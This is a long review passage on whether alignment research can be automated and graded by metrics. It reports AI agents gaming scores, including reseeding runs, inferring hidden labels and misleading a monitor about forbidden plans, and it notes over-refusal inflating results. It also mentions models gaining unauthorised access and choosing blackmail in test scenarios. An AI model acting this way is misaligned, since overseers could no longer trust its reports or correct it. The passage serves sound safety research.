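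This is partly because people also go to conferences to meet, and a speaker who can't answer questions is of little use there. But the rules also show which judgements proof checking leaves to people. If AI agents produced a thousand correct theorems about debate, a proof checker would accept them all, and someone would still have to work out which of them, if any, help to oversee a real model.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

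Most alignment theory cannot yet be stated as theorems. Researchers have developed a less formal kind of test for such work. The best-known example is eliciting latent knowledge, a problem the Alignment Research Center set out in 2021.

Suppose an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and people watch through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the lens. The system may have worked out that the diamond is gone, and people want to train a "reporter" that tells them what the system knows. They can reward correct answers only when they know the truth themselves. In those cases, an honest reporter gives the same answers as one that predicts what a person watching the camera would believe, so both earn the same reward. Their answers differ only when the camera is misleading.

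Researchers study the problem as a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker looks for a counterexample, meaning a way the method could produce a dishonest reporter. The builder then revises the method, and the two repeat the process.

For example, the builder might reward reporters whose answers help readers learn about the world. The breaker replies with a question whose answer nobody can check, such as whether the dark side of the moon is warmer than usual right now. A reporter could answer yes whenever a certain neuron in the system is active. The answer would be informative to a reader who knew the code, but it would be false about half the time. Such a code is plausible because a network trained to convert images from one style to another once learned to hide details of the original in patterns too faint to see.

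The grading resembles testing a jailbreak defence with adaptive attacks. One good counterexample defeats a proposal, but failing to find one shows only that the people who tried couldn't break it. A program can run an attack on a chatbot and record what happens, whereas a counterexample here is an argument about a model that nobody has built, so people have to judge whether it makes sense. They also have to judge how much it matters, because a method that fails in some conceivable case might work on every model anyone trains.

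Threat models also have no metric yet. Each describes a way things could go wrong. Experts can find contradictions in that scenario or test parts of it on current models, but no procedure can score how likely the whole scenario is.

### Why a safety assessment can be wrong

Before a company releases a model, someone has to combine theory, threat models and test results into one judgement. Bowkis and colleagues call this an overall safety assessment and define it as an estimate of the probability that the model is not scheming, or strategically pursuing a hidden aim. They argue that such assessments could be badly wrong even if nobody sabotages the research.

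The argument's first premise is that researchers can measure alignment only through proxies, such as honesty tests and model organisms. Someone then has to decide, for example, how much a result about a small model with a planted flaw shows about a large model without one.

The second premise is that the evidence is correlated. Studies share methods and assumptions, and reviewers share biases. If AI agents do the research, they may also share weights and training data. Several studies can therefore be wrong for the same reason.

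The third premise is that human judgement is unreliable on both points, which makes them hard-to-supervise tasks. These are fuzzy tasks on which people are systematically wrong, so their approval doesn't show that an answer is correct. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, an invisible medium through which most nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled. Physicists gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905. Physics could recover because experiments exposed the error, but with a dangerous AI system the event that exposes the error could be a catastrophe.

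A body of research could therefore pass extensive review, suggest that a model is safe and still be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written research to make this problem worse, because training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. The third is less certain, because the history of physics shows that experts can all be wrong together, but not how often they would be wrong about these questions. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models' intentions appear in their reasoning or their deception is obvious. The argument is strongest for future models whose misalignment doesn't show in either of these ways.

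### Ten studies with one assumption

A small calculation shows how much correlated evidence can mislead reviewers. Suppose they initially think there is a 20 percent chance that a new model is scheming. Ten studies each give it a test that a harmless model always passes and a scheming model passes half the time, and it passes all ten. If the studies are independent, a scheming model would pass all ten only once in 1,024 attempts, and by Bayes' rule the probability that the model is scheming falls to 0.02 percent.

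Now suppose that all ten studies assume the model can't recognise a test, and that there is a 10 percent chance this is false. If it is false, a scheming model passes everything. The probability that a scheming model passes all ten tests is then

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.101,

and the suspicion falls only to 2.5 percent, about a hundred times the first figure.

| What reviewers believe about the ten studies | Probability of scheming |
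|---|---|
| All are sound and independent | 0.02% |
| Each has its own 10 percent chance of a fatal flaw | 0.06% |
| All share one assumption, with a 10 percent chance that it is false | 2.5% |
| All share one assumption, which is false | 20% |

Independent flaws do little harm (second row), because the sound studies make up for the flawed ones. In the third row, a hundred more studies with the same assumption would lower the figure only to 2.4 percent. A single study that avoided the assumption, and was no stricter than the others, would halve it.

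The arithmetic is easy once someone supplies the 10 percent, but nobody has a grader that can check that figure. Some shared assumptions are obvious, as when two papers use the same interpretability technique. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from safety engineering that maps how pieces of evidence depend on one another. This would help with known dependencies, but the ones people have missed are more dangerous.

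### The test nobody can run

The most direct way to test whether a model is aligned would be to give it real power and see what it does, but that could be dangerous. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Griffin explains why this trade-off between direct and safe feedback may be worse for alignment than for research that makes AI more capable.

A company can often replace a fuzzy judgement with a later result. It may be hard to say whether a document about company culture is good, but the company can eventually look at its profits. A research idea is also hard to judge in isolation, but if it works, benchmark scores go up. Collecting this feedback may be slow or expensive, but it isn't dangerous in itself.

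Nobody can fix a misaligned superintelligence by releasing it and correcting its weights after it causes a catastrophe. Safer tests are less direct, and Griffin doubts some of them. For example, training a model to write alignment research that looks good to people might produce research that only looks good. He thinks a crux for automated alignment research is whether anyone can find tasks whose feedback is both fairly safe and fairly direct.

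Current models do provide some evidence about overall safety. When Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems in 2026, Anthropic learned that its audits had missed something, and the incidents were not catastrophic. Such incidents are direct evidence about the models involved. They are weaker evidence about a model capable of much greater harm, which might behave well until it had an opportunity that earlier models never had. Overall safety assessments therefore have no metric yet, because fully validating one would require the kind of harm that people are trying to prevent.

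### Partial graders for research judgement

Researchers may still be able to grade some of the skills that go into such an assessment, such as forecasting. A person or model can predict the result of an alignment experiment before anyone runs it, and researchers can then use a Brier score to compare the prediction with the actual result. Bowkis and colleagues consider training models this way, hoping that skill at predicting experiments carries over to predicting whether a model will scheme. They point out that the training can be no better than the experiments. A model that perfectly predicts the results of honesty tests may still be wrong about how other models behave outside those tests.

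Completed research projects could also serve as an answer key, provided they ended after the model's training cutoff. An agent would receive the notes, code and meeting records from partway through a project and try to continue it. Researchers would then compare its work with what people achieved.

Another proposal is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A second agent would read only those and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers, and its accuracy would be the first agent's score. This could run automatically and would give human reviewers much less to read. But if the original papers all shared a false assumption, the highest-scoring summary would reproduce it. To address that weakness, a different test would have one team hide errors in a collection of papers and another try to find them with the help of AI agents. As in an auditing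 game, success with planted errors might not carry over to natural ones.

Rubrics could grade research more directly. Experts would list what a good safety argument should contain, such as a statement of the assumptions it shares with earlier work, and a judge model would check each item. But a rubric covers only the faults its writers thought of, and it can fail under optimisation, as the written criteria for medical answers did.

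The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wants a benchmark that tests reward models on research advice, such as which experiment to run next. It asks researchers to validate the benchmark empirically and to show that scores don't simply rise as models get more computing power and more training on automatically checked tasks. Random scores would also meet that second requirement, so researchers have to show that good advice scores higher than bad advice, which requires someone who can tell the two apart.

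One way to start is with questions about proofs. Two debaters can see a textbook's proof of a theorem and argue about whether it uses a certain earlier result, while the judge can't see the proof. A dishonest debater can describe a different proof that is also correct, so the judge can't settle the question by checking the logic and has to consider which approach an author would likely take. The textbook provides the ground truth, but only about what one author did, and a researcher asking for advice wants to know what would work best.

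## AI agents set to work on the gradable problems

Research advice is hard to grade directly, but when a problem has a score, researchers can let an AI agent try its own ideas and see whether the score rises. Anthropic researchers and their collaborators tried this twice in 2026. In the first experiment, they gave agents a single score for scalable oversight. In the second, they gave agents several benchmarks for each of ten kinds of misbehaviour.

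### Nine agents and one score

In April 2026, Wen and colleagues set nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to work on weak-to-strong supervision. The agents' score was the performance gap recovered (PGR), which runs from 0 (no better than the weak supervisor) to 1 (as good as the strong model trained on correct answers). The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat (half a billion parameters), and the strong model was Qwen3-4B-Base (4 billion). A training run with models this small takes less than two hours.

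The models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Some of the test examples came from the same collections as the training data and others from two different benchmarks. The researchers removed the correct labels from the agents' workspaces. An agent could send its predictions to a separate server any number of times, and the server returned a PGR each time. The agents also shared findings and code.

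Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. The agents had much more working time, since two people working eight hours a day for a week put in only 112 hours. The researchers were also adapting known methods. The result is good evidence that agents can raise this score quickly and cheaply, but weaker evidence that they have better ideas than people.

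Several of the agents' methods estimated which of the supervisor's labels could be trusted. One checked, among other things, whether examples with similar representations in the strong model had the same label. It then trained the model on the half of the examples that looked most reliable, and reached a PGR of 0.75. Wen and colleagues call this idea "alien" but could still understand it, and they say that checking the agents' methods took far less time than inventing them would have.

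The agents did best when each had a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data. Without these starting points, they soon settled on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human PGR. They also did worse with a fixed workflow. When they could choose their own steps, they tested an idea with a small experiment before starting a full training run.

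### Other datasets and a larger model

The researchers then applied two of the leading methods to mathematics and coding, where the models had to judge whether a solution was correct. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives the best method's PGR as 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still double the human baseline. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding. It relied heavily on the strong model's predictions before training, which were much less accurate for code.

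A trial at production scale was less successful. Wen and colleagues adapted one of the agents' methods to Claude Sonnet 4 and improved its score on held-out data by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. According to the full report, this method had reached a PGR of 0.78, so it was not the one behind the 0.97, although Anthropic's summary describes it as the agents' most effective. The researchers suspect they failed to draw out Sonnet's knowledge because they only asked it to choose between A and B, without reasoning first. One trial can't show whether such methods work on large models, but Anthropic acknowledges that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given.

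### How the agents gamed the score

Wen and colleagues found four kinds of score-gaming, none of which they had predicted. Some agents used shortcuts in the data. In mathematics, for example, the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so an agent could ignore the supervisor. Some repeated a training run with different random seeds and kept the best result. Some inferred hidden labels from the scores the server returned. On the coding task, agents ran the programs the model was supposed to judge.

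The researchers disqualified the entries they caught, but when they patched the environment, the agents found new ways to cheat. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

The shortcuts also worked on the harder mathematics and coding problems meant to show whether a method generalised, because those problems shared the pattern that the agents had exploited. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing methods on entirely new datasets. They also acknowledge that unlimited submissions made their test set more like a development set. The 0.97 may therefore be too high, and the results on mathematics and coding are better evidence of what the best method can do.

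They conclude that automated research is already practical for gradable problems, and that the main bottleneck is now designing evaluations that agents can improve on without overfitting. Anthropic adds that it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, and that the agents are not general-purpose alignment scientists. It wants people to inspect the methods as well as the scores.

### Ten failures, each with several benchmarks

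The second experiment followed some of this advice. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that they had asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten alignment failures. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, training a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method they tried could use one graphics chip for about 30 minutes.

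The agents could not use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model. Before training, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and monitoring models checked whether the code followed the rules and matched the description. The table shows how far the best method closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
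|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States under pressure what it knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in its data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its text | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% |
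| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For each failure, the agents had three to five benchmarks or parts of benchmarks to improve on, plus a held-out one they never learned about. For deception, they worked on three parts of MASK, which compares a model's statements under pressure with its neutral answers. The held-out benchmark was DeceptionBench.

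For each benchmark, the share of the gap closed is

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

so a model that improves from 0.5 to 0.8 closes 0.6 of the gap. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. For three benchmarks, this is the cube root of their product. Suppose a method closes 0.6 of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on the third. The ordinary (arithmetic) mean is 0.4, but the geometric mean is

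(0.6 × 0.6 × 0)^(1/3) = 0.

An agent therefore can't make up for neglecting one benchmark by doing very well on the others.

The top method for every failure also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The trained models also did better on almost every failure in audits with Petri, in which one model tries to provoke misbehaviour in another. The Petri result is the strongest of these because Chen and colleagues used the held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods, but did not use the audits to choose methods.

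But a higher benchmark score did not always mean a better audit score. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the ranking. Petri scores run from 1 (best) to 10. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the middle of the ranking 5.4 and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Almost all the improvement was between the untrained model and the mid-ranked method. The researchers audited only four methods per failure, so they can't tell whether the gains stop there or become too small to detect.

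### One benchmark was not enough

Chen and colleagues also tested agents that had only one benchmark to improve on. For prompt injection, the winning method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that benchmark. On two others that it had not been optimised for, it closed 2.0 percent of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9 percent).

They repeated the test for jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each team working on a different benchmark. Every team raised its own score, but the winners' average score on the tests they had not worked on changed by no more than 0.03 on a scale of 0 to 1. A developer who saw only the benchmark being optimised would have thought the problem was largely solved.

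Over-refusal also inflated the scores. Among the methods from the team that worked on HarmBench, those that failed a separate check for over-refusal closed 80.1 percent of the gap, while those that passed closed 28.6 percent.

The same problem appeared when twelve agents spent a week training a 32-billion-parameter model to do well in Petri audits. The highest-scoring submission got 48.0 out of 100, but the researchers rejected it because the model refused too many harmless requests. The best submission they accepted scored 21.6, so without the check for over-refusal, the agents would have seemed to make more than twice as much progress. Over-refusal was a reason for 69 of the 73 rejections.

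### What the capability check let through

Training a model to behave better can also make it less capable, so the researchers tested the models trained with each method on college-level knowledge, school mathematics and instruction following, such as keeping to a requested length or format. They rejected a method only if the margin of error around the trained model's score lay entirely below the margin of error around the original model's score.

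Each score came from only 200 or 300 questions. With 200 questions, the margin of error is about 6 or 7 points either way, so a method could lower the score by roughly 11 to 13 points and still pass. All ten winning methods lowered scores for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12.0 points.

No single drop was large enough to fail the check, but together the drops are strong evidence of a real loss of capability. If training had no effect and the ten results were independent, all ten would fall in only about one in 1,000 experiments (1/2¹⁰). The results are not fully independent, because they share questions and some of the original models, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse in capability but does not show that capability is unchanged.

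Anthropic announced that the agents had improved all ten benchmark scores "without degrading capabilities". A retitled version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), says more cautiously that the methods largely preserve general capability. Halving the tolerance would require about four times as many questions and slow down every attempt.

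### Why the best of 150 scores is too high

The agents tried roughly 150 methods for a typical failure, and the reported figure is the best score among them. This selection biases the figure upwards, an effect called regressional Goodhart, because the best score is probably partly due to luck.

Suppose that 150 methods are all equally good and would each get 70 percent on an unlimited supply of questions. On a benchmark of 200 questions, about the average size here, the standard error of each score is

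√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.032,

or 3.2 percentage points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of 150 scores will on average be about 2.6 standard errors above the true value. The winner will therefore score about 78 percent, although it is no better than the rest. If the untrained model scored 50 percent, the winner really closes 40 percent of the gap but appears to close about 57 percent.

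Using several benchmarks reduces this effect. With four similar benchmarks, the random error in the overall score is about half as large, and the winner appears to close about 48 percent. The bias in the experiment was probably even smaller, because the methods differed in quality and all answered the same questions.

Some agents deliberately exploited this noise. Chen and colleagues searched the records of 1,601 methods and flagged 39 (2.4 percent) for cheating. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In ten, it had imitated a benchmark's format in its training data, and in eight, it had tried to mislead the monitor about a forbidden plan. Some methods fell into more than one category. Only one flagged method reached the top three for the failure it targeted, and none became a reported result.

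The actual share that cheated could be higher, because the search relied partly on what agents wrote in their reasoning. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, but warns that this may not be true of future models.

### An unfair contest with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who averaged two and a half years of experience in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours per idea, and the ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

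The contest was unfair because the researchers could not test or revise their ideas. The team implemented each proposal as written, while the agents learned from each attempt and could submit the best of about 150. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and improved the overall score. A second attempt might have fixed some of those. Chen and colleagues see the result as support for a division of labour rather than as a direct comparison. People would choose the benchmarks, agents would search for promising methods, and people would refine them.

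On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average over several runs, compared with 20 percent for the average human idea. But the agents' best method did only 20 percent better than the best human idea. Both used the same basic approach of training the model on its own honest answers so that pressure would not change them.

The researchers also started 30 new runs from the human ideas, and these runs did about as well as those in which the agents chose their own direction. This suggests that the agents' advantage came more from repeated testing than from better starting ideas.

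### A trial on Claude Opus 4.8

In most of these experiments, the agents trained models much weaker than themselves. In another trial, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The early version had received some alignment training, but not most of what Anthropic gives its released models. The agent could create training data but not change the training method.

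In about 60 hours, the agent tested more than 50 solutions. According to Chen and colleagues, the best one closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8, and used about 2,400 training examples. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its own procedure.

That comparison favours the agent. Anthropic's training has to cover far more than the ten failures that the trial measured. The agent also optimised for the Petri audit that produced both figures, so Petri was no longer an independent test. The 65 percent is the best of many noisy results. The researchers rejected solutions that made the model refuse more harmless requests or recognise tests more often, but they did not check whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks. This matters because companies train models on much besides alignment.

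The result is still notable because a weaker model greatly improved a stronger model's score. It does not show that the weaker model could find a failure nobody had thought to measure.

### Reading and trusting the agents' work

Bowkis and colleagues warn that agents may make mistakes that human reviewers don't look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called `scheming_test.py`, revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested.

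Chen and colleagues reply that their problem is comparatively safe to automate because they use benchmarks chosen in advance to judge whether a method works. This is a good answer to worries about how the best method is chosen, but it leaves open what a higher score implies about a model in use.

The agents' work can be hard to check even when its outcome has a score. Researchers at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, describe three of their projects in *automated alignment runs are hard to study*. Each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of jargon, and people who looked through them often got the wrong impression. Agents told to raise a score sometimes cheated blatantly, and the researchers found it hard to predict when they would. Other times, agents raised the score but misunderstood the purpose of the task.

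*BAITBENCH* (2026) tests whether agents take shortcuts planted in machine learning tasks, such as using test answers they have been told to leave alone. In preliminary experiments, agents were less likely to cheat when they had strict instructions to follow a scientific process and software that limited their freedom. The researchers did not repeat these experiments across many agents or runs. Such limits may also make agents less effective, as Wen and colleagues found with a fixed workflow.

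Optimising agents for a score does not necessarily make them cheat more. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes agents improved by repeatedly rewriting the software around the model and using a numerical grade to choose which versions to keep. On 38 test cases of a kind not used for the grade, the cheating rate fell from 55 percent for the first agent to 39 percent for a later one and 32 percent for the last. The fall is encouraging, but the sample is small and the final rate is still high.

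## Whether alignment research should be organised around metrics

AI agents can quickly raise the score on an alignment metric once someone has supplied the metric. Some researchers therefore want the field to develop more metrics and judge more of its work by them. Others think this would distract people from the understanding that alignment research most needs to produce.

### The case for metrics

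In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks compares alignment with neighbouring fields. People who design network architectures try to lower a model's error in predicting text, and people who develop reinforcement learning algorithms try to earn more reward in standard environments. Researchers in both fields agree that improving these numbers is probably progress. Alignment researchers find it harder to explain what they are trying to do. A method that stopped models from flattering users would be good, but alignment researchers might not count it as real progress on alignment if it did nothing about cheating on coding tasks.

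Marks and Leike between them supply an argument with three premises.

1. A field without agreed measures works badly. Marks complains that researchers can't tell whether debate or interpretability is paying off, so they argue about it and defer to a few leading figures, who disagree with each other. Newcomers don't know what to work on, and a team learns whether its project succeeded mainly from how people receive the paper.
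2. Several areas of alignment now have measures. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike names performance gap recovered (PGR) for scalable oversight, automated audits for released models and automated red teaming for control, which aims to stop a misaligned model from doing harm.
3. Other areas can get one. Leike suggests writing a rubric, optimising against it and repairing its faults, until it is hard enough to game that automated researchers produce something interesting.

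The measures in the second premise exist but are partial. PGR, for example, needs questions with known answers. The third premise is the weakest, because people can repair a rubric only if they notice that a high score no longer means good work. When a model trained on a medical rubric began to get worse, researchers could see it because they had a second, better grader, but nobody has such a grader for research advice.

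Leike writes that once people can't understand what a model is doing, alignment will feel like hill-climbing on an evaluation they can't look at and don't fully trust. But he thinks people first need only a model that does alignment research as well as they do, and they could still read that model's work. If it lacked good judgement about what to study, it could try many ideas, and people could keep the interesting results and have models replicate them many times.

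A reader replied to Leike that closely related models could make the same mistake when they replicate a result. The reader added that nobody can isolate the fuzzy parts of a project and check only those, because even choosing what to plot takes judgement.

### The exchange between Ngo and Marks

Richard Ngo replied to Marks that "numbers-go-up science" is an oxymoron. In his view, great science produces new concepts, and nobody can compare these with the old ones on a single scale. It would have been about as hard to predict which open problems in biology Darwin's theory would solve as to come up with the theory. Ngo argues that if physicists after Galileo had organised their field around a number, they would have lost most of what followed, because they couldn't have known which numbers mattered. He also blames much of the alignment problem on machine learning researchers improving scores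 without seeking deep explanations of what their systems do.

Ngo also objects that a bad metric is worse than none, because it misleads people. He sees most of the problems on Marks's list as healthy signs. He thinks newcomers should be unsure what to work on, because the field is confusing, and that good researchers can judge their own work without a score.

Marks answers that measurement can confirm understanding. Someone who claims an insight can demonstrate it by solving a problem that nobody else can solve, and can even choose the problem after having the insight. The atomic physicists of 1945 demonstrated theirs by producing a bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible. Marks also points out that Ngo's argument from the history of science applies to any concrete problem set in advance, whether or not it has a numerical score.

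This answer works well for insights that let people do something new, but less well for the discovery that a popular test measures the wrong thing, because that discovery might not raise any existing score.

Marks and Ngo agree on more than their opening remarks suggest. Marks accepts that bad metrics are worse than none, and says he is defending one metric, the success rate of auditing agents, rather than metrics in general. Ngo accepts that theories have to make powerful new predictions. They still disagree about whether anyone understands alignment well enough to choose a good metric in advance. Ngo wants junior researchers to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else, and expects any proxy they are given to be bad. Marks thinks auditing success could become a good proxy, and complains that Ngo never explains what is wrong with it.

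Another participant argues that a misaligned system might exploit whatever its auditors fail to measure, so even an auditor that found every planted flaw would not show that a new model was safe. AuditBench has since given both sides some support. It showed that tools that produce good evidence may not help an agent, but its ranking of tools depended on how researchers had planted the flaws.

### Facts about the world and standards people construct

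Lotfi and colleagues have a more general reason to doubt that benchmarks will advance alignment as they advanced AI capabilities. Researchers used to ask whether machines can behave intelligently, and now they also ask whether machines can do so while remaining aligned, interpretable and safe. The argument that these questions need different treatment has three premises, each of which holds for some problems but not others.

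The first claim is that facts about the world determine whether a machine has behaved intelligently. This is true of Go, whose rules determine who won. It is less true of translation, but the BLEU metric still helped developers improve translation systems, so a benchmark can be useful even when a task has no single right answer.

The second premise is that people have to construct the criteria for alignment through deliberation. Fairness is an example. Lotfi and colleagues cite Chouldechova's 2017 proof that some reasonable criteria of fairness are incompatible. Suppose a bank uses a program to predict which borrowers will default. In one group of 100 people, 50 would default, and in another group of 100, 20 would. In each group, the program catches 80 percent of the defaulters, and 80 percent of the people it flags really would default. It must then wrongly flag 20 percent of the people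 who would repay in the first group, but only 5 percent in the second.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters flagged | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
| Reliable borrowers flagged | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

By two measures, the program is equally accurate for both groups, but a reliable borrower in the first group is four times as likely to be flagged. Unless its predictions are perfect, it can't equalise all three rates across the groups, and no measurement can determine which rate matters most. By contrast, we can check the record to see whether a coding agent deleted a test and failed to mention it. People had to decide that they want agents to disclose such things, but that decision is not very controversial.

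The third premise is that decades of experience have shown that capability benchmarks track real progress, while nobody has shown this for alignment. This holds for audits, because researchers have no complete list of a model's natural flaws to compare with the planted ones. It does not hold for prompt injection, where researchers used adaptive attacks to show how much static tests had overstated the security of defences. People can therefore check whether this kind of score tracks its target.

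Lotfi and colleagues are right that nobody should assume benchmark methods will transfer to alignment. But these methods work for some alignment problems and not others, so researchers have to test the assumption one problem at a time.

Lotfi and colleagues want to keep metrics, but they object to letting scores dominate decisions about publication and funding before anyone has validated them. They suggest that conferences rank papers separately by different criteria, such as novelty and benchmark performance, and accept the best from each list. Part of their reason is that a benchmark for neural networks would not have rewarded the mathematical core of backpropagation, the standard method for training them. That core first appeared in a 1970 master's thesis on rounding errors that did not mention neural networks.

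They also argue that the field loses only some efficiency if they are wrong, but may be discarding the ideas it most needs if they are right. Whether lost efficiency is the smaller harm depends on how much time there is. Leike warns that automated research could make AI much more capable before people have worked out how to align superintelligence, and in that case inefficiency would be harmful too.

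### Safety benchmarks that track capability

Some safety scores rise whenever models become more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use that word for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. To find out which benchmarks make this easy, they first gave each of 26 chat models a general capability score,

*w*₁*b*₁ + *w*₂*b*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*b*₁₂,

where each *b* is the model's standardised result on one of twelve capability benchmarks. The weights *w* come from principal component analysis, which finds the combination on which the models differ most. This one score captured 70.8 percent of the variation in the twelve results. The researchers then calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark, with higher safety scores always meaning safer behaviour.

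| Benchmark | What researchers used it to study | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Scalable oversight | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Moral judgement | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Alignment with human preferences | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Scalable oversight | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful conduct in games | −0.50 |
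| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68. A company could therefore expect to improve on the first five tests just by training a more capable model. On the last two, more capable models tended to behave worse.

A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful. Ren and colleagues measured how well models answered the questions in QuALITY and GPQA, but oversight researchers can use such questions to measure how much a method helps a weaker judge. Similarly, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy across language models, but researchers can still use it to compare calibration methods on a single model. Comparing a model with itself before and after training removes much of the confounding by capability. Chen and colleagues did this when they tested their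 agents' methods, so the gains can't be due to a switch to a larger model. However, a low correlation with capability does not show that a benchmark measures safety well.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four newer benchmarks for AI agents, using up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Its main score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction *π* of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" gets

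F1 = 2*π*/(1 + *π*).

In R-Judge *π* is 0.527, so the score is 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models with valid results scored. The link with capability also depended on which score was used. Results on MMLU, a test of college-level knowledge, correlated at 0.71 with balanced accuracy on R-Judge but at only 0.16 with the share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless.

Wang and colleagues also found that correlations from a few models can be misleading. With seven models, recognising harmless records seemed to trade off strongly against refusing harmful tasks (a correlation of −0.64), but with 18 models the trade-off disappeared (0.02). More capable models also seemed more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios, but that correlation shrank from −0.44 to −0.16 when the researchers added more models. The negative figures in the 2024 study may therefore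 be less stable than they look.

It is unclear whether one number could summarise alignment. In Wang and colleagues' study, three benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reanalysed the 2024 data and found that benchmarks that don't track capability also mostly correlated little with each other, except for three jailbreak tests. But *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 37 behaviours and found a general factor behind them, though some of that agreement might come from testing them all within the same framework. Until researchers resolve this, a developer who improves one safety score has little reason to expect the others to improve.

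### Where the effort goes

Critics of metrics worry that researchers will neglect whatever has no score. Lotfi and colleagues cite an analysis of 110,000 AI papers in which the diversity of topics had stagnated, and a study of 41 million scientific papers in which AI tools increased individual output but narrowed the range of subjects. They acknowledge that computing costs and commercial interests also contribute. Neither analysis is specific to alignment.

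The evidence about alignment is more anecdotal. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026) that the main bottleneck is turning vague concerns into precise questions, such as defining deceptive alignment well enough to be confident that a test measures the right thing. Three of the five research agendas he considered had not found the right questions, and he knew of no good benchmark for the skill of finding them. His impression was that Anthropic's oversight team was training models on fuzzy tasks but not working on the theory of oversight, and that Google DeepMind had trouble filling theory positions.

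Other evidence is mixed. The interpretability teams at both companies have moved towards work with quicker practical feedback, which fits the worry, though Anthropic's team gave urgency as one reason. But much of Anthropic's oversight research in 2025 focused on hard fuzzy tasks, which are among the most difficult to score. These examples are consistent with a shift towards scored problems but don't establish one, and without counts of papers, staff or funding, nobody can say how large any shift is.

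Researchers also need not work more on scored problems just because agents do. If agents can do that work cheaply, researchers could spend more of their time on the rest. Africa recommends this, advising funders to pay for precise questions and good judgement instead of the capacity to run experiments.

### From empirical to conceptual research

Carlsmith proposes a way for the scored and testable work to help with the rest. His plan has three steps.

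1. Automate empirical alignment research. People can evaluate experiments about as well here as in other sciences, so they have a good chance of getting AIs to do this work at the level of top human experts.
2. Use these AIs to improve evaluation. They could run huge numbers of experiments on which oversight methods help a judge, what interpretability tools reveal, and how models behave when they move from tasks people can check to tasks people can't.
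3. Use the improved methods to evaluate conceptual research, and so automate that too.

The second step could improve oversight, making it easier to judge a piece of research directly. It could also teach people more about how AIs behave, which could give them reason to trust research they can't fully judge, much as they rely on a colleague they know to be careful and honest.

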